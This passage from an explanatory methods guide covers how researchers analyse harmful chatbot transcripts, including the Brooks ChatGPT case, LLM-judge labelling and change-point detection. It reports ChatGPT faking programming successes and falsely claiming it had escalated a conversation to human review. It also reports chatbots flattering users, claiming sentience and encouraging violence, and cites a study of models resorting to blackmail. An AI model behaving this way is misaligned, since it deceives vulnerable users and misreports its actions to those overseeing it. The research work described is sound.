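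The programs had looked like independent confirmation to Brooks, who had no training in computer science. The Times found that ChatGPT started by writing real programs and, when those made little progress, reported successes that hadn't happened. Tao said that language models often "just cheat" when asked for code to verify a claim. An analyst who can't follow the mathematics can still test a program that supposedly breaks encryption by giving it a message encrypted with a secret key and seeing whether it recovers the text. The one expert who replied to Brooks in May had suggested a similar test and sent him puzzles to crack.

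Other claims need different checks. ChatGPT had no means of observing an intelligence agency, so its statement about surveillance was a guess at best, even if it was true. It also told Brooks that it could work on the problem while he slept, which it couldn't. The analyst needs to know how the product works to check claims of that kind.

### Adler's reanalysis

Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the log with Brooks's permission. His analysis, published in October 2025, begins after the belief had collapsed, when Brooks wanted OpenAI to know what its product had done. ChatGPT told Brooks it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for ...". A few hours later, Brooks asked about the report's status. ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

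None of this had happened. Citing Adler's analysis, Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. ChatGPT had also told Brooks that his words of distress automatically set off such a flag. That might have been true by chance, but ChatGPT's message wasn't evidence either way.

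Adler knew from his years at OpenAI that the chatbot had lacked this ability. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that its insistent messages made him wonder whether the company had added the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

OpenAI is not a neutral source. Adler has warned, in a passage that Santa Clara University quotes, that AI companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. Admitting that ChatGPT had misled a distressed customer was embarrassing, but admitting that the reports had arrived and nobody had acted on them would arguably have been worse. Still, Adler's knowledge of the system makes the company's answer more credible.

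The promise was also believable because OpenAI does have people who read conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material. According to a New York Times article also quoted in *Chatbot Psychosis*, the company's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

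Analysts should be as suspicious of ChatGPT's later confession as of its earlier boasts. It produced documents for Brooks with names like "gaslighting log", and explained that its training to follow patterns had created a feedback loop. Milton writes that Brooks took these reports to lawyers. The explanation may be roughly right, but ChatGPT generated it for an angry user who wanted an admission, after weeks of agreeing with him. When he wrote "You are dangerous", it told him he was right to say so. Researchers at Stanford suggest that companies prevent or limit messages in which chatbots misrepresent their sentience or abilities. An analyst can use such messages to show what the model told the user, but should rely on other evidence to explain how it works.

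Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's customer support, describing a severe psychological impact and offering the full transcripts. After an automated screening message, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He answered that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up, and advised him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. Eventually he got a reply that seemed to come from a person and acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". These emails are not in the ChatGPT log, and an analyst who had only some of them could easily conclude that OpenAI never acknowledged the problem, or that it did so promptly.

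Adler then ran the chatbot's messages through a set of classifiers, programs that decide whether a text belongs to a given category. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them publicly earlier that year. Landymore reports that the classifiers flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and affirmation of his "uniqueness" in more than 90%. Milton gives the figures as 86% and 91%, and adds that they come from one conversation of more than 200 messages, a small part of a log with over 5,000 exchanges. A single conversation isn't a random sample, so these rates may be higher or lower than those for the whole log. With a random sample of 200 replies, the 86% would be within about five percentage points of the true rate.

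Adler argues that OpenAI would have seen the warning signs if someone there had been using its own tools. The figures partly support this, since the classifiers would have responded strongly to at least one of Brooks's conversations. But we would also need the classifiers' results for ordinary users to know whether they could have picked him out. If they also found unwavering agreement in 80% of replies to ordinary users, Brooks's score of 86% would hardly have stood out.

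### Searching many transcripts

In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that people had shared online since May 2023, according to a passage of the article on Slashdot. Its reporters reviewed more than 100 that were unusually long and identified dozens with delusional characteristics, such as the validation of pseudoscientific or mystical beliefs. Brooks's log shows in detail how one belief grew, but his case could have been a rare exception. The Journal's review makes that unlikely, because its reporters found similar conversations among many people who had never contacted a reporter.

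We can't tell from this collection how common harmful conversations are. Suppose the reporters found 40. Dividing by the 96,000 transcripts gives 0.04%, which is probably too low even for this collection, because nobody had read most of the shorter ones. Dividing by the 100 or so long ones gives about 40%, but that rate applies only to conversations the reporters had picked for their length.

Each user had decided to share a conversation, so the collection was not random, although Landymore called it a "random assortment" in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*. Someone who believes he has solved physics has an obvious reason to share his conversation, while someone who has confided a paranoid fear may prefer to keep it private. The collection could therefore contain too many grandiose delusions and too few of other kinds.

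The Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* credits the Journal with revealing that longer conversations were more likely to lead users into delusion. The reporters' review of shared chats can't establish this by itself, because they would also need to find fewer delusions in a fair sample of short conversations. Even then, the delusions might have made the conversations longer, since a person who thinks he is saving the world has a reason to continue. *DelusionEval* is better evidence on that question because the researchers varied how much of the conversation history each model received.

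## Labelling a transcript message by message

Before researchers can say that a chatbot flattered a user in most of its replies, they have to define flattery and apply the same definition to every reply. Adler could use classifiers that OpenAI had already built, but researchers with other questions usually have to write their own definitions. Each behaviour they define is called a code, and a message either shows it or does not. A codebook is the full set of codes, with their rules and examples.

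For their March 2026 study, Moore and colleagues labelled 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations between 19 users and chatbots. They used 28 codes, ten for the users' messages and 18 for the chatbots', which required roughly 5.5 million yes-or-no decisions. A person who needed ten seconds for each decision would take about 15,000 hours. The researchers had a language model do the labelling and checked samples of its work by hand.

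The labels cover only one branch of each conversation, normally the one that was current when the user exported it. The counts therefore exclude replies that the user rejected and regenerated.

### Writing the codebook

Five members of the team first read samples from the logs, and three logs in full, and listed what they noticed. They also drew on questionnaires that psychiatrists use to rate psychotic symptoms. The first list had 53 codes. In three rounds, the researchers labelled messages by hand, had the model label the same messages, and rewrote the rules where the labels differed. They chose the final 28 codes by weighing how worrying each behaviour was and how often it came up.

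A behaviour without a code can't appear in the results. The codebook has six codes for sycophancy, but none for a chatbot that questions a false belief or suggests talking to a friend about it. So the study can estimate how often the chatbots endorsed delusions, but not how often they pushed back.

Most of the work goes into borderline cases. The code for a chatbot claiming to be sentient covers any statement that it is conscious or has feelings, including "I love you", but not everyday phrases such as "I understand what you are saying". For each code, the codebook also gives up to 12 examples of messages that do and don't fit. "What I felt from you was true" counts as a claim to sentience, but "I am the lattice, the echo, the spiral itself" doesn't, because it isn't clearly about a mental state. It would probably count under a separate code for metaphysical themes.

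Nearly every rule also excludes text meant for someone other than the user. If a user asks for a love poem to send to his wife, the "I love you" in the poem doesn't count as the chatbot's own declaration of love.

### Prompting a judge and choosing a cutoff

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a message shows a given code. Moore and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each decision, they gave it the rule, some examples, the message and the three messages before it. The judge wrote a short rationale, quoted the words that supported it, and then gave a score from 0 to 10. Because the score comes last, it can depend on the rationale. The quotations make the judge's work easier to check.

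The researchers then converted each score to a yes or no. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a yes, but the codes about self-harm and violence, and a few others, required nine. A higher cutoff usually improves precision (the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour) but lowers recall (the share of real instances that the judge finds).

When a model judges a transcript several times, the number of positive verdicts required to flag it can change the results a great deal. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) reports a test on 30 short dialogues written by the model Claude. In ten the user formed a one-sided attachment to the chatbot, in ten the chatbot was merely sycophantic, and the other ten had neither problem. Claude then judged each dialogue five times after every message. When all five verdicts had to be positive,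 it flagged all ten attachment dialogues and no others. When three were enough, it also flagged six of the sycophantic dialogues, and when one was enough, it flagged nine of those and three of the ordinary ones. The perfect score under the strictest rule may not carry over to real conversations, since Claude wrote the dialogues to fit the categories it was later judging.

Cutoffs can also differ between studies that use the same codes. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used a cutoff of five for the four codes that cover encouraging or discouraging self-harm and violence, while the March study had used nine. They also used a different judge, GPT-5.1, and showed it more of the conversation, so the rates for those codes aren't comparable across the two studies.

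### Measuring agreement

To check the judge, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that it had flagged and ten chosen at random, for a total of 560. Three people labelled each message. They saw the same three preceding messages as the judge, but not its answer. The majority view became the human label.

| | People said yes | People said no |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge said yes** | 183 | 116 |
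| **Judge said no** | 8 | 253 |

The judge agreed with the majority on 436 of the 560 messages, an accuracy of 77.9%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two sets of labels:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each side gave the same number of yeses but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

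The judge's label was yes 299 times and the human label was yes 191 times, so by chance both would be yes about 299 × 191 / 560 = 102 times. The same calculation for no gives 261 × 369 / 560 = 172. That makes 274 agreements by chance, so kappa is (436 − 274) / (560 − 274), or 0.566.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among three or more raters. It uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each message, which for three raters is 1 if all agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. The raters were unanimous on 413 messages and split on 147, so the average share is 0.825. They said yes 34.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.345² + 0.655² = 0.548. Kappa is then (0.825 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or 0.613.

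Moore and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with their majority label, 0.566, as comparable to the agreement among themselves, 0.613. This makes the judge look slightly better than it should, because a majority of three is steadier than any one person. We would expect a good rater to agree with the majority more often than two individuals agree with each other.

The random messages better show how the judge performs on a whole log, because half of the full sample was chosen from flagged messages. On the 280 random messages, the judge's accuracy was higher than on the full sample, at 87.1%, but its kappa was lower, at 0.448. Marking the code absent from every message would have been 91.1% accurate, since people found it in only 25. The judge marked the code present in 49 messages, and people confirmed 19 of those. If the same held across the logs, the judge's counts would be about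 twice what people would find, averaged over all the codes.

The errors are very uneven, as this selection of chatbot codes shows. The percentages in the second column are the judge's.

| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages | Flags that people confirmed | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.54 |
| Ascribing grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.17 |
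| Misrepresenting its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Endorsing a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Claiming sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0.79 |
| Romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Encouraging or facilitating violence | 0.1% | 3 of 10 | 0.88 |

Each row comes from only 20 messages, so the confirmation rates are rough. But the figure for grand significance looks much too high, and people didn't agree on that code either. No message in the sample got that label from all three raters, so the rule itself probably needs revising. For encouraging violence, people agreed well with each other and the judge was usually wrong, so a better prompt or a different model might help.

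However, a different model isn't always clearly better. On the 16 chatbot codes in *DelusionEval*, Gemini had the higher kappa (0.562 against 0.509), while GPT-5.1 had the higher accuracy (79.8% against 77.9%).

Errors in the labels also carry over into later work. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the delusion labels to model how user and chatbot influence each other. It reports a precision of 0.67 for the users' messages, so people rejected a third of the flags they checked.

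### Checking rare codes by hand

When harmful messages are rare, most of a judge's flags can be wrong even if it labels almost every message correctly. The 19 users sent about 181,000 messages, according to Mehta and colleagues' totals. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless messages as suicidal, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would produce about 180 false flags. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 real cases in these logs, so even if the judge found all of them, nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong. These false flags would also outnumber the 151 confirmed suicidal and violent messages combined.

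The actual judge did much better. It flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 69, or 85.2%. For violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 of 133, or 61.7%. That is about one false flag per 15,000 harmless messages for suicidal thoughts and one per 3,500 for violent thoughts. Even at that rate, more than a third of the flags for violent thoughts were false. People had confirmed a higher share of these flags in the small validation sample, eight out of ten.

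Two people can easily read 214 flagged messages, but a company using the same tool on live conversations would have a harder task. At a billion user messages a day, one false flag per 15,000 messages would produce about 66,000 false alarms daily for suicidal thoughts alone. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and step into the conversation, but acknowledge that keeping false positives down remains a challenge. They recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to narrow down what people then read.

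Checking the flagged messages doesn't show what the judge missed. An analyst would have to read nearly 8,000 random unflagged messages, and find no suicidal ones, to be 95% sure that the judge missed fewer than 69 suicidal messages and so found at least half. Reading the messages that scored just below the cutoff is probably more efficient, because missed cases are more likely there, but it won't find messages the judge scored far too low.

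### What the labels showed

Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in most of the chatbot messages in these logs, but their figures vary. Their preprint gives more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another, and the summary they published with the citation for the conference version gives more than 70%. They call reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user said, the most common kind, at 36.3%, but their own frequency table lists positive affirmation at 65.0%. A kind listener would do both, and the study has no ordinary conversations for comparison.

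These percentages are averages of the 19 users' individual rates, so a heavy user counts no more than a light one. This is sensible because one user accounts for 31% of all the messages, but it can change the results a lot. The chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages to the average user, but in about 21.5% of all chatbot messages combined, because a few people had very long romantic conversations.

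Claims of sentience are among the better-supported findings, because people confirmed nearly all the flags they checked. On average, the chatbots made such claims in 21.2% of their messages, and did so at least five times in 18 of the 19 logs. Moore and colleagues also say that all 19 users misconstrued the chatbot as sentient, but the code for this is looser and includes questions such as "Do you feel angry?", which a sceptic might also ask.

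The claim that more than 45% of all messages show signs of delusion depends on a broad definition. The delusional category includes the code for metaphysical themes, which covers souls and astrology. The narrower code for endorsing a delusion excludes common beliefs like astrology, and the judge applied this code to 15.5% of user messages and 29.4% of chatbot messages.

Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. The figure's caption calls these numbers odds ratios, which exaggerate the effect when read as "times more likely". If the chatbot normally expresses romantic interest in 30% of three-message stretches, an odds ratio of 7.4 raises this to 76%, which is about two and a half times as likely. The link to sentience also comes partly from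 how the labels are defined. "I love you" counts as both romantic interest and a claim to have feelings, so a chatbot that returns the user's affection gets both labels.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings 66.2% of the time, more often than they discouraged self-harm. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time, in about seven messages. They responded worse to violence, discouraging it only 16.7% of the time and encouraging it 33.3% of the time, in about 28 of 82 cases.

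One sentence in the preprint also gives 17% for encouraging violence. The summary linked to the conference version repeats 33.3% for encouraging and 16.7% for discouraging, so the 17% is probably the figure for discouraging violence, mislabelled.

The 33.3% figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers read every flagged user statement but checked only a sample of the labels on the chatbots' replies, and in that sample they confirmed three of the ten flags for encouraging violence. The flags are probably more reliable right after a genuine threat, when encouragement is a real possibility, but nobody has reported how much more. Second, only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, so those two may account for much of the rate. Jared Moore described these exchanges as "edge cases" within the group, according to Futurism's *Crunching Numbers*, but called the failures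 to intervene "obviously concerning".

### Codes and the length of a conversation

Moore and colleagues also asked whether some behaviours go with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted a regression over all the messages that could have had it:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining length with the code to the remaining length without it, at the same relative point in the conversation. The ratio was above two for romantic interest from either side. Claims of sentience and grand significance were also associated with longer conversations.

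The regression can't show that romantic messages keep people talking. If a conversation has *L* messages and a fraction *f* of them have been sent, *L*(1 − *f*) remain. So when we compare messages at the same fraction, we are comparing the total lengths of the conversations they came from. A ratio above two means that romantic messages tend to come from long conversations. The romance may prolong the conversation, or it may appear because the conversation is long.

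Suppose a chatbot turns romantic after the hundredth message of any conversation, and that this has no effect on when users leave. Halfway through a 20-message conversation, the chatbot has not turned romantic and 10 messages remain, while halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, it has and 500 remain. The regression would show romance having a huge effect on how many messages remain, even though it has none. Real conversations in the study varied even more in length, with a median of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067.

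The user's own feelings could also explain both the romantic messages and the long conversations. Someone who has fallen for a character will write romantic messages, receive them, and stay for hours. The equation has no term for differences between users. The researchers' margins of error account for the similarity between one person's messages, but that doesn't remove this confounding.

They acknowledge that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement". An analyst could improve the comparison by using conversations from the same user and comparing them at the same message number, such as the fiftieth. But to find out whether romantic replies prolong conversations, someone would have to vary the replies.

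### What the labels miss

Fiction is a particular problem for a judge that is given only four messages. If a user set up a story 40 messages ago, the judge may label a character's threat as the user's own. Moore and colleagues revised their prompts many times to separate role-play from sincere statements, and they say the tool still makes mistakes. Irony causes similar trouble. "Sure, you're my soulmate now" could be a joke or a confession, and the user's earlier tone may be the only clue.

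Even someone who has read everything may not be able to tell where role-play became belief. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. There may have been no single message at which this belief began. The codes also differ in how they treat role-play. A romantic scene between user and chatbot counts as romantic interest, but it counts as delusional only if someone seems to believe it.

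The labels miss euphemisms partly by design. The rule for suicidal thoughts requires an explicit statement, which reduces false flags but leaves out users who only hint, so the 69 confirmed messages probably undercount the times users were thinking of suicide. By contrast, one of the codebook's examples of a chatbot encouraging self-harm never mentions death or injury. It ends "You. Will. Release.", and a reader needs the surrounding conversation to see why that is dangerous.

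Labelling messages one at a time can miss meaning that builds up over weeks. One participant invented a ritual greeting, "the wave is fleeting", to check that they were still talking to the same chatbot. On its own, the phrase looks like a line of poetry. None of the 28 codes captures what it meant to the participant, who took it as evidence that a particular being had survived from one session to the next.

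Totals also leave out the order of events. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in 20-turn test conversations, points out that two conversations can have almost the same number of messages with a given behaviour and still develop quite differently from turn to turn. Ten endorsements of a delusion followed by ten corrections would give the same totals as ten corrections followed by ten endorsements, but the second conversation would end with the chatbot endorsing the delusion. A count also gives every message the same weight, so a reply that helps a user plan a suicide counts the same as one that flatters a business idea.

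People who label harmful transcripts usually know how they ended. All the raters in the Stanford validation had co-written the paper, and they knew that every log came from someone who had reported harm. "You're on the right track" reads differently when you know that the user lost his job over the idea. Three raters with the same hindsight can agree and all be too harsh, so high agreement doesn't rule out this bias. The judge wasn't told what had happened to the users, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it agreed better with people who did know. Researchers could measure how much hindsight affects the labels by mixing in messages from ordinary users and giving them all to outside raters who don't know which are which.

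## Finding where a conversation went wrong

Labels show which replies in a transcript were bad, but readers usually also want to know where the conversation went wrong. A turning point is the message, or stretch of messages, after which a bad outcome became much more likely. In practice, people use the term for the first bad reply, the point where bad replies become more frequent, or the last point where a different reply would probably have changed the conversation's course.

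These can fall on different messages. In an invented conversation, a user works out a theory of gravity with a chatbot, and an analyst marks each of the 20 replies with a 1 if it endorses the theory and a 0 if it doesn't:

0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1

The first bad reply is reply 3, and bad replies become frequent from reply 11. In reply 14 the chatbot encourages the user to leave his job and work on the theory. He resigns that evening, so this may have been the last point at which a better reply could have saved his job. An engineer looking for what triggered the bad replies would start with reply 3, but a lawyer arguing that a safer product would have prevented the loss would care more about reply 14.

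The first bad reply is the easiest to find, and some researchers choose conversations by where it occurs. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation came after the opening turn. But one wrong label can make the first bad reply appear many turns away from where it really is. If an LLM judge wrongly flags 5% of good replies, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of wrongly flagging at least one in 20. Someone should therefore read the first few flagged replies before building an argument on them.

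A turning point may also lie between conversations. Half of the conversations in the Stanford logs had 14 messages or fewer, according to Moore and colleagues, so a belief that lasted for weeks probably ran through many conversations. It helps to arrange all of a user's conversations by date and treat them as one series, marking where each one starts.

### Expert judgement

Helen Toner identified an early compliment as the turning point in the Brooks transcript. On the first day, Brooks said that current methods of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". In the article that DT Next reprinted, Toner said that ChatGPT's tone had been "pretty straightforward and accurate" until then, when it began to flatter him.

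This is a claim about a shift in tone, and other readers can check it by labelling the replies before and after the shift. It doesn't show that a plainer reply at that moment would have prevented Brooks's three weeks of delusion. He was still sceptical at midnight, when he asked whether he sounded delusional, and an honest answer then might have ended the delusion. ChatGPT's false claim to have broken standard encryption was perhaps even more important, since it gave him a reason to warn the authorities.

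Toner also knew how the conversation turned out. Suppose that one conversation in ten contains an early compliment like this, and that one in 10,000 becomes delusional. Even if every delusional conversation contained such a compliment, only one in 1,000 conversations with a compliment would become delusional. The compliment may still have mattered to Brooks, but nobody reading it at the time could have predicted what followed.

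Blind rating by several readers reduces this problem. Each reader gets the transcript one reply at a time, without the ending, mixed with ordinary conversations that began in a similar way. After each reply, the reader estimates the chance that the user will come to believe something false, and the analyst looks for replies after which most readers' estimates rose. Some agreement will happen by chance. If two readers each pick one of 100 replies at random, their picks will be within five replies of each other 10.7% of the time. If pairs of readers come that close in half of all transcripts, they are probably responding to something in the text. The method won't work for a case as famous as Brooks's unless the readers haven't heard of it.

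### Change-point detection

Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for finding where a series changes abruptly. For labelled replies, the analyst compares the explanation that the rate of bad replies stayed the same throughout the conversation with the explanation that it changed after a particular reply.

In the invented conversation, 2 of the first 10 replies are bad, as are 8 of the last 10. If every reply has a 50% chance of being bad, the probability of this exact sequence is 0.5²⁰. If the chance is 20% for the first 10 replies and 80% for the last 10, the probability is 0.2⁴ × 0.8¹⁶, which is 47 times as high.

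That comparison overstates the evidence for a change, because the analyst chose the best-fitting place and rates after seeing the data. A Bayesian version averages over all 19 places where the change could have happened and over all possible rates. It gives a ratio of only 3.3, below the common threshold of 9 for accepting a change. Even if there was a change, the probability that it came between replies 10 and 11 is only 25%. Longer conversations provide clearer evidence. With 4 bad replies in the first 20 and 16 in the next 20, the ratio would be well above 9.

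Both calculations treat the replies as independent, which they aren't. Bad replies can come in runs even when nothing about the chatbot or the user has changed, and a long run can look like a change point. A judge that also reads the preceding messages can make this worse, because one flagrant message may affect how it labels the next few.

The rate must also start low enough for a rise to be detectable. If ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly as often in its first replies to Brooks as in the rest of the conversation Adler tested, a change-point test for agreement would find no shift in that conversation. The shift may have come in an earlier conversation or in another behaviour, such as false claims about what ChatGPT could do.

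When there is a change, its date can suggest a cause. A jump on the day of a model update suggests that the update may have caused it, while a jump on the day the user stopped sleeping suggests that his own state had changed. If both happened on the same day, the date can't be used to tell which one caused the jump.

### Regenerating the replies

To find out whether a different reply would have mattered, an analyst has to look at what else the chatbot could have written. In resampling, the analyst cuts the transcript after a given reply, has the model continue it many times, and measures the share of continuations that become harmful. Repeating this after every reply shows where that share jumps.

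Suppose an analyst generates 100 continuations of the gravity conversation from just after reply 13, and 40 end in a resignation. From just after reply 14, 85 of 100 end that way. Reply 14 then raised the risk by 45 percentage points. If the share stays above half from there on, reply 14 was also the last point at which a different reply would probably have changed the outcome. The margin of error for a share near one half is about 10 points with 100 continuations and 18 points with 30, so detecting a small jump takes many continuations.

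Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for every token of short texts by GPT-3.5. At each token they tried up to ten probable alternatives and generated 30 continuations from each. They then measured how far the mix of final answers had moved from where it started, and ran Bayesian change-point detection on that measure. In one text, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token. There the model wrote "Mia", and the continuations switched to Mia Sara.

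Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such jump, or change point, in 63% of the answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 27% to 43% of the answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, and in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. Short stories are probably the closest of these to a chat, and only 7% of them, or about two of the 30 texts, had a change point. Yet the researchers estimated that the model had, on average, only a 27% chance of getting through a story without picking a token that would have changed the outcome a lot. A text can therefore have no visible turning point even though many small choices along the way could have changed its ending.

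The procedure used about a million tokens per text. For a long chat, regenerating whole replies would be more practical, starting with every twentieth reply and then narrowing the search around any jump.

Writing a better reply by hand takes fewer resources, but it can mislead. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of models that resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted to discourage blackmail usually had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at the same point worked much better, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. When the researchers removed a sentence, its content often came back later in the reasoning. Similarly, if an analyst replaces a chatbot's compliment with a neutral reply, the compliment may reappear two replies later, and the analyst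 may wrongly conclude that the compliment made no difference.

A related method looks for moments at which the next reply matters, without using the reply that was actually sent. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, applied it to text conversations between people in crisis and human counsellors. After each message from the person in crisis, a language model generated ten replies that the counsellor might send. For each of these, a second model forecast the probability that the person would abandon the session. The score for the moment is the variance of the forecasts:

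PIV = Var[P(person leaves | conversation so far, possible reply)]

Forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% give a high score, while forecasts of 78%, 80% and 82% give a low one, even though the second situation is worse because no reply is likely to help much. A message like "I'm not sure what to do anymore" scored high, while one like "I already tried everything, okay?" scored low.

Counsellors took 7.5 seconds longer on average to answer at high-scoring moments, which suggests they also sensed that the reply mattered. Their replies at those moments changed the forecast more, about equally often for better and for worse. However, the forecasts were only 73% accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish cause. To use the method on chatbot logs, someone would need to train a forecaster on many conversations that ended well and many that ended badly, and outside researchers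 have few that ended well.

Researchers have so far established only the simplest form of resampling on real harmful logs. Moore and colleagues generated one new reply to each user message in the *DelusionEval* excerpts. Delusional behaviours appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the researchers selected the excerpts for bad behaviour and other models wrote some of the original replies. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-4o could often have replied differently.

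The study can't show where a different reply could have changed the course of a conversation, because the researchers returned to the original text after each new reply instead of continuing from it. Researchers could generate many full continuations of a real harmful log, but nobody appears to have published such a study. It would also require a simulated user, who might not react as the real one would have.

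### Measuring drift inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can read in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three such models answer questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the mean of all the characters from the model's average activations in its normal role as an assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the reply resembles the normal assistant rather than some other character.

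The researchers then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B at first gave hedged answers about whether it was conscious, and its value on the axis fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned worried relatives, it replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

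A sudden drop in the value may only mean that the user has changed the subject, so it is not necessarily the turning point. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and less on where the model was before. The model can also return to its normal range, as Qwen did when a user who had made it play a dealer in inside information asked a series of practical questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

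A low value is also an imperfect sign of harm. A model's position in one turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the next at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. They replayed conversations with the same user messages while stopping the activations from falling below a set value on the axis. With this limit, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion. Llama 3.3 70B, which had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, treated the user's messages as signs of serious distress. In principle, an analyst could replay a conversation repeatedly, switching the limit on one turn later each time, to find the last turn at which it still prevents the harm.

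Outsiders can't do any of this with the transcripts that matter most, because they have no access to ChatGPT's activations. They could run a ChatGPT log through Qwen, but they would be measuring Qwen's activations as it processes the log, not GPT-4o's activations when it wrote the replies.

### How user and chatbot influence each other

The messages themselves can still reveal something about who is pushing whom. Mehta and colleagues, in a paper from April 2026 that they later revised, fitted a statistical model to the delusion labels of 390,447 messages from 19 users. It has four pathways of influence:

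| Pathway | Name in the paper | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | Belief reinforcement | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | Belief mirroring | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to self | Belief entrenchment | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | Self-consistency maintenance | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

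Each delusional message acts as an impulse, which adds one to a running total *z* for the pathway. The total then decays exponentially, shrinking by the same factor at every turn of the speaker under influence:

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

where *uₜ* is the number of new impulses. The totals start again from zero in each conversation, so the model ignores anything that memory carries over. Two pathways act on each speaker, one from the other party and one from the speaker's own earlier messages. They determine the log-odds that the speaker's next message is delusional, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*:

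log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

For the chatbot, the baseline α averages −2.57, which corresponds to a probability of about 7% that its next reply is delusional. With average parameter values, one delusional message from the user raises that probability to 21%. Five delusional replies in a row raise it to 60%, even if the user has written nothing delusional.

To test whether the chatbot influences the user, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway from the model and fitted it again. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits, was −128,698.67 with the pathway and −130,192.91 without it. Twice the difference gives a chi-squared statistic of 2988.49. The test has three degrees of freedom because the pathway adds three parameters (its average strength, how much that varies between users, and its decay rate). A useless pathway would produce a statistic above 7.8 only 5% of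 the time, so chance can't explain the result. But averaged over the 180,921 user messages, the improvement is small, making the observed labels about 0.8% more probable per message.

A user's delusional message has a strong effect on the chatbot that fades fast, while the chatbot's has a weaker effect on the user that fades more slowly. The two are equal when

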